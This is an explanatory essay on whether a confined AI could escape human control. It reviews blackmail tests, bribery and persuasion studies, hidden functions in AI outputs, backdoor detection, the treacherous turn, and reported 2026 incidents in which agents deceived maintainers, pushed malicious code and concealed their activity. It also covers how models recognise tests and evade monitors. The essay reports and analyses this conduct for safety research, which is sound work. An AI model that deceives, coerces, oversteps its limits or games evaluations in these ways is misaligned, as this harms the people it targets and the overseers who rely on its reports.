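The researchers revised the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave. They closed off alternatives by implying that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind and that the board could not be reached. They also acknowledged that putting the affair and the shutdown so close together may have prompted the models to connect them.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) compares research on AI scheming to the flawed attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s. It argues that when researchers give a model a role, a goal and a harmful way of achieving it, the model may be following instructions, and much of the apparent menace comes from the fictional scenario. It also says that such studies often lack control conditions, though this criticism is less fair to the blackmail tests, which had one.

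The blogger Nostalgebraist was harsher, calling the approach "deeply, offensively unserious work". In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, thezvi replied that Nostalgebraist had raised very good points but that the demand for rigour was absurd. The purpose of the tests may explain some of this disagreement. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment team who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point was to have something "visceral" to describe to policymakers. An experiment designed for that can show that a behaviour is possible, but we shouldn't expect it to show how common the behaviour is.

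The models may have recognised a test and played along. To check, the researchers ran another 500 trials in which Claude Opus 4 first had to consider whether the situation was real. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the trials where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in an evaluation. This is some evidence that it was not only playing along, but it is not conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour.

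A later explanation from Anthropic partly supports the critics. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted overwhelmingly of ordinary chats and hadn't prepared it to act as an agent with tools. Faced with the blackmail scenario, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. So there was an element of role-play, although a real Kyle would still have received the threat.

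Newer models do much better on the original test. Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 gets a perfect score, according to heise online's *Anthropic finds answer*. When *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran the blackmail scenario and a related one about corporate espionage, models from several developers mostly refused, and some ran out of space before they finished deliberating.

A good score on a well-known test may, by itself, be weak evidence that a model will behave well elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test, but Kutasov and colleagues found that it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training. They had more success with training that taught the reasons for good behaviour. For example, training a model on conversations in which it advised users about their ethical dilemmas also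 improved its behaviour as an agent.

At least one AI agent has also attempted coercion outside the laboratory. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous agent called MJ Rathbun, which submitted code to matplotlib, a widely used charting library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the code, the agent published a personal attack on him to pressure him into changing his mind. It could publish the attack because it had access to the open internet, which a boxed system lacks.

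### Do people break rules for a benefit?

The best experiment on this question, *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), asked 1,817 people to roll a die in private and report the result, paying them 50p for each point they reported. Some first read advice encouraging them to lie or to be honest, written either by a person or by GPT-J, an early language model.

Honest reports would have averaged 3.5. People who got no advice reported 3.98 on average, and those who read the AI's dishonest advice reported 4.59, almost the same as those who read dishonest advice from humans (4.58). Telling people that the advice came from an AI made no difference. The AI's advice to be honest also made no difference, with an average of 4.00, so we shouldn't assume that a system urging good conduct would cancel out one urging bad conduct.

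The AI in this experiment didn't pay anyone. The money was already available, and the AI's advice seems to have helped people feel justified in taking it. The result is therefore relevant to a boxed AI with nothing to offer, because an employee may already stand to gain from bending a rule. But nobody could catch the participants, the extra 0.6 points were worth only about 30p, and only one participant in ten received their winnings. In terms of the inequality, *V* was very small and *C* was close to zero apart from guilt. We can't infer that people would accept a large bribe at a large risk.

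A trusted adviser also doesn't automatically change what people do with money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) asked people how they would split a £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. People rated GPT-5.5's advice much more convincing than another participant's. But the average donation was £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and these differences were too small to be statistically reliable.

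This AI wasn't trying to achieve anything, though. It mostly went along with what people already wanted, and explicitly or implicitly affirmed their choice in 87% of conversations. When Hackenburg and colleagues told an AI to raise money, donations went up. The lottery result is a reason not to measure a system's influence by how much people trust it, but it provides little evidence about a system with an aim of its own.

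Prison staff are probably the closest human comparison for bribery. Prisoners rarely talk their way out, but they do sometimes pay officers to break rules. In 2013, US federal prosecutors charged 13 officers at Baltimore's city jail with helping a gang smuggle in phones and drugs. A phone gives a prisoner a wider channel to the outside world without freeing him, which is also what the boxed system would gain by bribing the head of the group.

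The comparison has clear limits. Prisoners can have friends outside who hold and deliver money, which largely solves the problem of making an offer credible, but the boxed AI has nobody. Prisons also have many inmates making offers to many officers over many years, so a few officers may take bribes even if nearly all refuse. Official counts of charges or dismissals don't show how many refuse, because they leave out officers who aren't caught. The cases do show that training, rules and the threat of prosecution don't stop every guard from taking a bribe.

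### AI agents that already pay people

Some AI agents can now pay people directly. RentAHuman, a website launched in February 2026, lets them advertise tasks to human workers. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* reports that the site had more than 11,000 job ads. It also reports that one agent helping to run a convention paid a person to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

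The number of ads is probably misleading. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found only 303 public listings on 20 February, while the site's homepage gave a total of 12,049. The 303 listings were for exactly 12,049 workers, since a single ad could be for hundreds. The median pay was $25 per worker. About a third of the listings came through software interfaces, which both people and AI agents can use, and 35 of the 37 listings marked as completed showed no worker hired.

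*Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) counted 779 task listings by the end of May. Only 72 were labelled as coming from an agent or bot, and these came from 20 displayed names. More than half of the 779 had already been cancelled. So there is good evidence that people and some agents advertise for human help, but much less that agents regularly get it.

RentAHuman also has an escrow system, which holds the payment and releases it when the worker finishes. In principle, the worker doesn't have to trust the agent to pay, which solves the problem that makes a boxed AI's promises so weak. But the agent needs an internet connection and money to use the system, and a boxed AI would first have to get both from a gatekeeper.

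Agents that do have money got it from people. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a corporate card and internet access, and told it to run a shop in San Francisco at a profit. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* recounts that Luna advertised jobs, interviewed applicants by phone and offered some work after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes. Sometimes it didn't tell applicants it was an AI unless they asked.

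Luna hired two full-time workers this way, but Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs them and guarantees their pay. They took a lawful job with a human employer, so their wages never depended on Luna keeping its promises.

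## Could useful answers be Trojan horses?

Manipulation and bribery depend on someone agreeing to something, such as giving the AI an internet connection. A Trojan horse only requires someone to use what the AI produces. For example, an employee might ask the AI for a program to schedule deliveries and install one that works well but also does something the company doesn't know about.

The argument that this could happen has four steps:

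1. People run a boxed AI because they want inventions, programs and plans that they couldn't produce themselves.
2. They put these outputs to use.
3. They can't fully check them first.
4. So an output can do what people wanted and also serve a purpose of the AI's, without anyone agreeing to let the AI out.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, since they describe why anyone would build such a system. The argument depends mostly on the third. The fourth is only that an output *can* have a second purpose. For a Trojan horse to succeed, the system would need to have such a purpose and know enough about the outside world to design an output that achieved it.

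In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a request for new technology is already an "incredibly rich channel of influence". They compare checking a superintelligent system's invention to studying a machine from an advanced alien race that has a strong incentive to trick you. For the AI to have this influence, their imaginary gatekeeper, Alice, only has to carry out steps she doesn't fully understand, which is hard to avoid if she is helping to build something no human could have built alone. They add that people often mistake this for a claim about manipulation, but Alice doesn't have to be gullible.

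The alien comparison fits some outputs much better than others. An engineer could learn nearly everything important about an alien hammer in an afternoon. The people running a boxed AI also choose what to ask for, and if they can't follow an answer, they can ask for a simpler one. But Yudkowsky and Soares are right that people need to check both whether an output does its job and whether it does anything else. A week's use will show whether the scheduling program schedules deliveries. The second check is much harder, because nobody can list everything else the program might do.

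### Products, advice and predictions

A product, such as a program or a machine part, can have a function that its designer hasn't disclosed. The function is in the product, so a good enough inspection would find it, but testing might not. Suppose the function operates in one of every million possible conditions and testers try 10,000 conditions at random. Their chance of seeing it is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000, or about 1%.

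The box makes this harder for the system too. Once the product leaves the building, the system can't send it a signal, so the function has to depend on conditions that the system could anticipate from inside. A function that almost never operates would also be of little use to the system, unless the system could predict when the function would operate.

Advice can extend a system's control even if it contains nothing hidden. Suppose the company asks for a delivery plan, and ten possible plans have costs within 1% of each other. The system recommends the one that leaves the company most dependent on its future advice. An auditor would find that the figures are correct and the plan is close to the cheapest available. To notice the added dependence, someone would have to compare the plan with the other nine and ask what each would change besides cost. Even that comparison wouldn't prove intent,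 because a harmless system might have picked the same plan.

A prediction can change what it predicts. Suppose the company asks what share of a supplier's customers will leave this year, and publishes the answer. If the forecast is below 50%, most customers stay calm and 10% leave. If it is 50% or more, they panic and 80% leave. Let *f*(*p*) be the share that leaves after a forecast of *p*. The forecast comes true if

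*f*(*p*) = *p*

This holds for both 10% and 80%, so the system can choose whether the supplier loses most of its customers, and its forecast will be exactly right either way. People usually judge forecasters by their track record, but checking it would not reveal this choice.

A system could do this without being hostile. If its developers trained it only to be accurate, it might come to favour forecasts that help make themselves true. Keeping the forecast from the supplier's customers would prevent the panic, but the staff who read it would still act on it. Researchers have also proposed oracle designs that remove the system's incentive to steer.

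### An answer that people could check but not produce

The third step of the argument is plausible because people usually find it hard to judge work they couldn't have done. Mathematics is the clearest exception.

On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released a 111-page AI-generated proof about matrix multiplication, a basic operation on tables of numbers. The proof concerns how quickly the number of steps grows as the tables get larger. For two tables with *n* rows and *n* columns, the obvious method takes about *n*^3 steps. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Andreas Maier, 2026) explains that decades of work had brought the exponent down from 3 to about 2.371, and that many researchers expected the true value to be 2. The new paper proved that it is exactly 9/4, so no method can do better than about *n*^2.25.

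This was well beyond what experts thought they could do. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he had never expected proving any value above 2 to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous open problem in his field.

People can still check the result, because OpenAI formalised the exponent in Lean, a program that verifies that every step of a proof follows from a few basic axioms. A human only has to read a short file stating what the proof establishes. According to Andreas Maier, the file lists the permitted operations, counts each as one unit, requires the answer to be exactly right and gives the exponent as 9/4. Lean checks the rest in the same way, regardless of who wrote the proof or why.

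Nobody has to trust OpenAI's computers either. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the proof separately and ran it through two different checking programs, which both accepted it.

The check covers only the formal statement, though. That statement omits the division that the paper's main theorem allows, as well as the paper's more precise bound for each table size. Papers in the same collection that haven't been formalised are less certain to be correct. In October OpenAI withdrew three of them after a sign error came to light.

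The matrix paper also contained an important result that OpenAI hadn't pointed out. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that two outside researchers, Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, noticed while reading the proof that one of its intermediate steps implied that a circuit for deciding whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list itself. Nobody had proved a result of this kind for any non-trivial problem, and this one had been open since the 1970s. Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" and said that researchers don't yet understand how the model arrived at the bound.

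Nothing suggests that the model was hiding this result, and mathematicians were glad to have it. But OpenAI had published an answer, with a formal proof that it was true, apparently without noticing one of the most important things in it. If the unnoticed content had been harmful, the formal check would not have revealed the harm. A correct proof can be dangerous, for instance if it contains a fast way to break a widely used code.

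### Extending the method to software

In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) warned that an oracle could give answers that are hard to verify and use them to carry out plans its user doesn't know about. They saw mathematics as a good place to start making oracles safer, and recommended connecting software that calculates mathematical answers to software that checks proofs.

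An operator could apply the same approach to programs, rejecting any program that comes without a formal proof that it meets a written specification. Sarma and Hay noted that such proofs were often harder to construct than even very rigorous ordinary mathematics, so engineers mostly kept them for critical software and hardware. If the AI can write the formal proof as well as the program, people have much less work to do.

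The specification then becomes the weak point. Lampson's confined program could leak data by varying how heavily it loaded the computer. A valid proof that such a program calculates every bill correctly would not reveal the leak unless someone had thought to include the load in the specification. Writing a complete specification can be nearly as hard as listing everything the program shouldn't do.

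### Bulldozers and economies

People mostly want more ordinary things than theorems from an AI, such as the improved bulldozer that Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom use as an example in *Thinking inside the box*. Engineers can compare the design with existing bulldozers, calculate the load on each part and drive a prototype around a closed site. They can ask what every part is for and remove any they can't explain. If the machine misbehaves, they can stop making it.

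None of this provides the certainty of a Lean proof, because a physical test covers only the conditions that someone tried. But a conventional bulldozer has few places to hide anything that matters. That would change if the design included a huge control program or a material nobody had studied before.

A plan for a whole economy is near the other end of the scale. There is only one economy to try it on, and the results take years to appear. A war or a bad harvest may change them, so even a clear failure might not show whether the plan was at fault. By the time people decide to abandon it, firms will have closed and workers will have moved. The plan also affects almost everything, which leaves much more room for side effects that favour the AI.

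Armstrong and his co-authors therefore prefer questions whose answers people can check, reverse and understand. Checking catches a problem before anyone uses the answer, and reversibility limits the damage afterwards. Understanding helps with problems that nobody thought to test for, since an engineer who knows how a machine works may notice a part that shouldn't be there.

An answer can have one of these qualities without the others. Lean has fully checked the matrix exponent proof, but people still understand it poorly. The claim "Cut this tax and investment will rise" is easy to understand but very hard to check. Answers are often only partly reversible. For example, a company can uninstall a program but can't undo what it did while running.

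How much less useful the rule makes the AI depends on how much work it takes to check an answer compared with producing it. Suppose 20 engineers would need a year to design the improved bulldozer themselves, and five engineers can check the AI's design in four months. The company uses 20 engineer-months instead of 240, so it can be very careful and still save most of the work. If its engineers insist on understanding every part as well as if they had designed it, checking might take 150 engineer-months, and the company would lose most of the benefit.

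Operators may be unable in practice to check the economic plan well enough, and then the rule means not asking for it. This is a serious loss, because many of the problems people most want help with, such as poverty, look more like the economy than the bulldozer. Operators can recover some of it by asking for smaller things. For example, they could ask for a program that finds errors in tax records and leave tax policy to people.

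Waiting can also help. In early October, OpenAI released the proof that 9/4 is achievable, and by the end of November several mathematicians had proved it again in their own ways, including Rafael Pass, who gave an independent constructive proof. So people may come to understand an answer they couldn't have found, if they can wait before using it. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that using a boxed AI at all gives up the safety of the box, but this approach gives up speed and some of the uses instead. It shares the weakness Vinge identified in strict rules, because competitors who skip the checks will get their results sooner.

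### Can inspectors find what someone has hidden?

The largest body of evidence on finding hidden content comes from a similarly named problem, in which a person tampers with an AI model so that it behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, then does what the person intended. A boxed system would design its Trojan horse itself. But the Trojan horse could be a new AI model, and trained models are about the hardest products to inspect, because nobody wrote their contents by hand.

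IARPA, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, began work on its TrojAI programme in 2020. The programme aimed to produce software that would "quickly, accurately, and robustly detect Trojans" before anyone deployed a model. *Trojan force* (Sawers, 2026) describes how researchers built large sets of models, planted triggers in some of them and challenged outside teams to work out which ones.

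The results in Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, fall well short of that goal. Methods that looked for statistical oddities in a model's internal numbers were fast but became much less effective as models grew. Methods that reconstructed the trigger worked better on larger models but needed far more computing power. A detector that worked on image models often failed on language models. Even after finding a trigger, the teams couldn't be certain they had removed it completely. The report calls traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's large language models.

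Some models also had weaknesses that nobody had planted. For example, a model might learn to associate cows with grassy backgrounds, and someone could exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. So if engineers found a strange weakness in something a boxed AI had designed, they might not be able to tell whether it was deliberate.

One set of experiments looks much more encouraging. Reese and colleagues describe simple detectors that examined the internal activity of 40 language models to try to recognise when a planted behaviour was active. The average score was 0.935 and the median was 0.993, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.998 when the planted response came immediately after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could appear anywhere later in the text.

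However, the researchers had trained these detectors on labelled examples of the triggers they were looking for, which people inspecting a boxed AI's work wouldn't have. The scores also came from whichever layer of each model gave the best result, which slightly inflates them. In another experiment, they used a method that learned without labelled examples, and couldn't conclude that it had found anything related to the trigger.

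The TrojAI teams had other advantages. They knew that some of the models contained triggers, they could run the models as often as their computers allowed, and the people who planted the triggers were no cleverer than they were. A very capable system might hide things better, and its operators wouldn't know whether there was anything to find. But engineers understand hydraulic pumps far better than anyone understands the inside of a language model, so while the results are a strong reason not to accept a large trained model from a boxed AI, they are only a weak reason to distrust its bulldozer designs.

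### Traits that pass through data

Plain data from an AI can pass its traits to a model trained on that data, so accepting data is not necessarily safer than accepting a finished model. Cloud and colleagues found this effect in 2025 and called it *subliminal learning*. In one example, they told a language model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers sometimes became obsessed with cats too, although the data never mentioned them.

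According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Another group then reported it in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

The 2026 paper disputes how general the effect is. It argues that subliminal learning is a by-product of LoRA, a method that adapts a model with less computation by training a small set of extra numbers and leaving the original ones unchanged. If so, developers may be able to avoid the effect by training their models differently. But the paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its training service works, so there is still some doubt about what caused the original results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1.

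For a boxed AI, the finding matters mainly if people use its output to train another AI. Reading the data first wouldn't be an adequate check, since a reader would see only numbers. Using the data on an unrelated model would be safer, because Cloud and colleagues didn't see the effect when the two models had different origins. In the experiments, the trait spread by accident, so they don't show that a system could choose which traits to send. They also give no reason to think that the numbers would change the preferences of an employee who read them.

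## Could it gain ground by deceit, and have real systems tried?

Besides hiding something in an answer, as with a Trojan horse, a boxed AI could deceive its operators about its own aims or abilities. Suppose the six employees have used their system for a year and found nothing wrong with its work. The head of the group reads the transcripts, decides that the locked room is now an unnecessary expense, and approves an internet connection. Nobody has broken a rule or accepted a bribe, and the system may never have asked for the connection. Even if the system was only pretending to behave well, the decision was sensible given the evidence available.

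An AI could produce a year of correct delivery schedules in order to look trustworthy. Unlike a bribe, this gives the employees nothing to report, and it may not involve a false statement. It would still qualify as deception under the definition in *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), which counts a system as deceptive if it regularly causes false beliefs in people in pursuit of something other than the truth, whether or not it has beliefs of its own.

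A system could also appear less able than it is. If the staff think it can barely write a working program, they may install its programs without much checking. But the company might replace a system that looks incompetent, and people don't usually give more access to a tool that performs badly. The system would do better to be excellent at scheduling and seem poor at whatever its operators fear.

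### The treacherous turn

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, gave the best-known account of how a boxed AI might deceive its developers in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He argued that developers couldn't safely release an AI just because they had watched it behave well in a box for a long time, since a friendly system and an unfriendly one would both behave well there. An unfriendly system that understood its position would cooperate while it was weak, in order to get out, and stop once it was strong enough that people couldn't prevent it from getting what it wanted. Bostrom called this change the *treacherous turn*. He added that such a system might also hide its abilities, for example by deliberately failing some of the harder tests.

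We can write the system's choice as an inequality. Let *q* be its chance of achieving its aim by acting now, from inside the box. Let *g* be the chance that good behaviour earns it wider access, and *Q* its chance of success with that access. Pretending is the better choice if

*g* × *Q* > *q*

A well-built box makes *q* very small. If *q* is 0.1%, pretending is better even with a 10% chance of wider access and a 5% chance of success afterwards, which multiply to 0.5%. So a stronger box gives a hostile system more reason to look harmless. The operators can also reduce *g*. If the company has firmly decided never to connect the system to anything, a year of good conduct gains the system only more influence through its answers. But the company then can't use the box as a trial period, which was the attraction for Chalmers and probably for the head of the group.

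The argument depends on the demanding assumption that the system has lasting aims. A system concerned only with the question in front of it has no reason to give anything up today to gain access next year. If the operators wipe its memory after every conversation, it can't remember a plan, but it might still arrive at the same plan each time if its aims stayed the same. Wiping its memory therefore makes the pretence harder but doesn't rule it out.

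The system also has to know its situation, including that people are judging it and what would change their minds. A language model's training data probably includes a good deal about AI boxes, so this condition looks easier to meet than it did in 2014. Knowing when to stop pretending is harder, because the company could stage a false release by connecting the system only to a simulated internet. A system that stopped pretending there would reveal its deceit.

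Finally, the system has to keep up the deception. The 1,500 conversations a year that give it many chances to persuade staff also give it many chances to slip up. If each conversation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a visible slip, the system has only about a 22% chance of getting through the year without one. However, somebody has to recognise the slip, and a revealing answer might look like one of the many ordinary mistakes AI systems make.

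One objection is that unless a system becomes good at deceit suddenly, its first attempts should be clumsy enough for developers to notice, which would give them time to react. Bostrom thought that people might draw the wrong lesson from this period. If early systems cause accidents and more capable ones cause fewer, people might conclude that greater capability makes a system safer, which stops being true once a system is capable enough to pretend to be safe. Developers who train away each clumsy attempt may also unintentionally favour attempts that they can't detect.

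Bostrom also described a turn that involves no pretence. A system might cooperate sincerely for years and then, as it became more capable, discover a way of meeting its goal that nobody had considered or wanted. Even a perfect lie detector would give no warning, because the system would not have been lying.

A much simpler kind of misleading behavior needs none of these assumptions. Park and colleagues describe an experiment with evolving computer programs, in which a safety test was meant to eliminate variants that copied themselves too quickly. The programs evolved to "play dead" during the test. They did this without planning or understanding the test, because variants that kept still during it survived. Training that rewards a model for passing tests could in principle produce similar behavior, which would mislead the model's operators even if the model had nothing resembling an intention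 to escape.

### The July 2026 test

AI systems had misled people before 2026, though mostly in games or under close supervision. Meta's CICERO played the board game *Diplomacy* and could only exchange messages and moves with other players. It arranged with Germany to attack England, then promised England it would defend it. In 2023, testers gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a way to message a hired worker, and it pretended to be a person with poor eyesight to get the worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out bots.

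The most serious case on record took place in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. The institute was testing how well AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge by finding a protected piece of data on a simulated network. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the challenge 122 times across seven models. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous behaviour.

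In the worst run, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 looked beyond the simulated network to a real open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. It submitted a malicious change, researched the project's maintainers, and created several false identities to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered coming back under a new name.

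The maintainer refused the change. A member of the public suspected the code and opened it in a secure environment built for the purpose. On 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems, and within about an hour the institute had stopped every run. Its investigations found no real-world harm, but it said the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, because people's vigilance had stopped the agent where no technical barrier would have.

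AISI counted 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs. Seventeen came from Mythos 5 and two from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs included such actions. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and materials it had left behind. According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), Anthropic called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

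Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. According to AISI, it was trying to finish its task. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to conclude that no solution existed within the rules, which probably pushed it towards solutions that broke them. That can't be the whole explanation, because in other runs the agent misbehaved even though it had what it needed to solve the challenge properly. The institute also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not been clear that models trained to behave well needed that instruction.

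### Did the model think the maintainer was real?

During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. If it mistook a real person for a simulated one, its behavior would look more like an error than a lie.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), a study for AISI, tested this explanation by replaying the incident with simulated replies. Models on long tasks periodically condense their work into a summary and continue from it. The researchers took such a summary from just before the model submitted its code and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or stopped it to ask questions.

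After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task, but it attacked anyway. With all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25.

That last result is alarming, but it also shows that a plain prohibition, which cut the rate from 100% to 12%, did far more than any number of facts. The prohibition was in the model's own notes, but operators normally put such limits in their instructions, where a model might give them more weight.

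Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the reasons Mythos 5 gave for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument across the models they tested. One of the most common was that the project contained a file for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. Another was that the exercise must have a solution, so the maintainer must be part of it. All the bad arguments favoured the conclusion that would let the model continue. Mythos 5 used them more than less capable Claude models did, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. The researchers call this *motivated reasoning*.

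This differs from the deceit that Bostrom described. A system hiding its intentions would deny that the attack was harmful when asked, but Mythos 5 often admitted it. The false identities were meant to deceive the maintainer, but the model seems to have treated its operators more as people it didn't need to think about. This reading is tentative because it relies on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, which both come from the system under investigation.

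Other models showed the same gap between answers and actions. In the replays, six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they answered that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never did. The result depends somewhat on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only for Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

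### Cases closer to home

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents, in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The developer had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. This is the closest case to a boxed AI in the 2026 record, although the models did nothing to create the open connection.

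In the worst of the four, Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and through one of them the model reached a real security company's database. Unlike the attack on the maintainer, this one succeeded. A different model, which Anthropic uses only internally, stopped its attack when it realised its surroundings were real. That may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most replays.

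Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four cases, no coordination between agents and no goals beyond the assigned task. It searched about 481 million transcripts for other cases and found none as severe. In July it suggested that the models attacked because they believed everything was simulated. By September it had withdrawn this suggestion and acknowledged that it shouldn't have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude wrote.

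In the assessment, Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when the researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answer. A model whose answers depend on who is reading gives its operators a slightly false picture, even if it has no larger plan. Anthropic also tried out some new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event to look for sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's conclusion that the environment was simulated, a convenient conclusion that the model had apparently argued itself into. Employees who supervise a boxed AI by reading its reasoning could make the same mistake.

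### Newer models and the suspicion of being tested

To find out how common the July behaviour was, Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, several times each. As in the incident, each model started with notes on its earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason it gave when it did not.

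| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
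| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, at the bottom, both scored zero, but Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be wrong or out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it wouldn't work. GPT-5.5 might therefore score above zero in an easier setting. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because it ran out of space in 153 of its 200 runs.

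The newest Claude models made far fewer attempts than Mythos 5, with one in 300 runs for Mythos 5.1 and none in 300 for Opus 5.5. But they also wrote much more often that they might be in an *alignment evaluation*, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Mythos 5 wrote this in only 2% of runs. AISI's researchers therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better conduct and how much from recognising tests. Anthropic had suggested in September that additional training might explain a decline in biased reasoning across its models. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes Anthropic and AISI as disagreeing over the cause.

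Suspecting a simulation and suspecting an alignment evaluation can push a model in opposite directions. A model that concludes nothing around it is real may attack more freely, since nobody would get hurt, while one that suspects someone is checking its conduct may hold back. GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, which makes its 32% hard to interpret. But it is dangerous for a model to wrongly believe it is in a simulation, as the maintainer's experience shows, and OpenAI has found a model writing that it was in one in 0.76% of the company's internal use.

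A calculation shows why a model's ability to recognise tests weakens the evidence they provide. Suppose a company initially thinks there is a 10% chance that its system is hostile. A harmless system passes every test. A hostile system that can't recognise tests has a 50% chance of passing each one, so its chance of passing ten in a row is about 0.1%. After ten passes, the company can lower its estimate to about 0.01%.

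Now suppose that the hostile system recognises 90% of tests, behaves well in those, and fails half of the rest. It passes any one test with a probability of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95, and ten in a row with a probability of about 60%. After ten passes, the company's estimate of the probability that the system is hostile has fallen only from 10% to about 6%. The company would need roughly 135 passes to become as confident as it was in the earlier case, assuming the system's chance of recognising each test is independent of the others. If the system can recognise every test the company is able to build, passing them gives no evidence that it is safe.

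The 90% figure is invented, and the example assumes more than the newer models' written suspicions show. A model can suspect a test without knowing that it is in one, and a perfectly well-behaved model could have the same suspicion. Suspicion by itself is not evidence of bad aims, but it removes most of the value of good behaviour as evidence of good aims. Apollo Research (2026), which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, adds that more capable models will probably also be better at hiding that they recognise a test.

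Looking only at the runs where a model expressed no suspicion doesn't solve the problem. If a model voiced suspicion in 90% of 300 runs, only 30 would be left, and even if it behaved well in all 30, its true rate of misconduct could be as high as about 10%. The model may also have suspected a test in those runs without saying so. When AISI's researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment evaluation in 45% of cases, though it had raised the idea unprompted in only 2%. More realistic tests and records of how models behave in ordinary use would help, but the operators of a boxed system may have few such records.

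### How near this comes to a boxed AI

Experts disagree about what the July incident shows about AI systems. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks". On this view, people built agents to find weaknesses and put them in permissive or faulty environments, and the agents did what they were asked to do. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, answered that agents from several developers keep choosing routes their operators hadn't authorised, even though the developers have very large financial incentives to prevent it.

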